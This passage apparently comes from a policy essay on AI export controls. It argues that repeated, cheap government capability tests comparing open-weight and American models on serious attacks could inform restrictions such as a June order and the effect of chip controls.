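This evidence could change a decision like the June order. Cutting foreigners off from an American model protects little if they can download an equivalent. In July, no open-weight model yet matched the American models for the most serious attacks. If the next one does, there will be little case for another such order.

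A lag of a few months is harder to interpret as evidence about chip controls. It could mean that the controls are achieving little, or that there would be no lag without them. Officials cannot distinguish these possibilities from a single measurement, but a series might help, especially if they compared the gap before and after a change such as the November rule. A full attempt in the British government's simulation cost about £65, so the tests are cheap enough to repeat for every major release.
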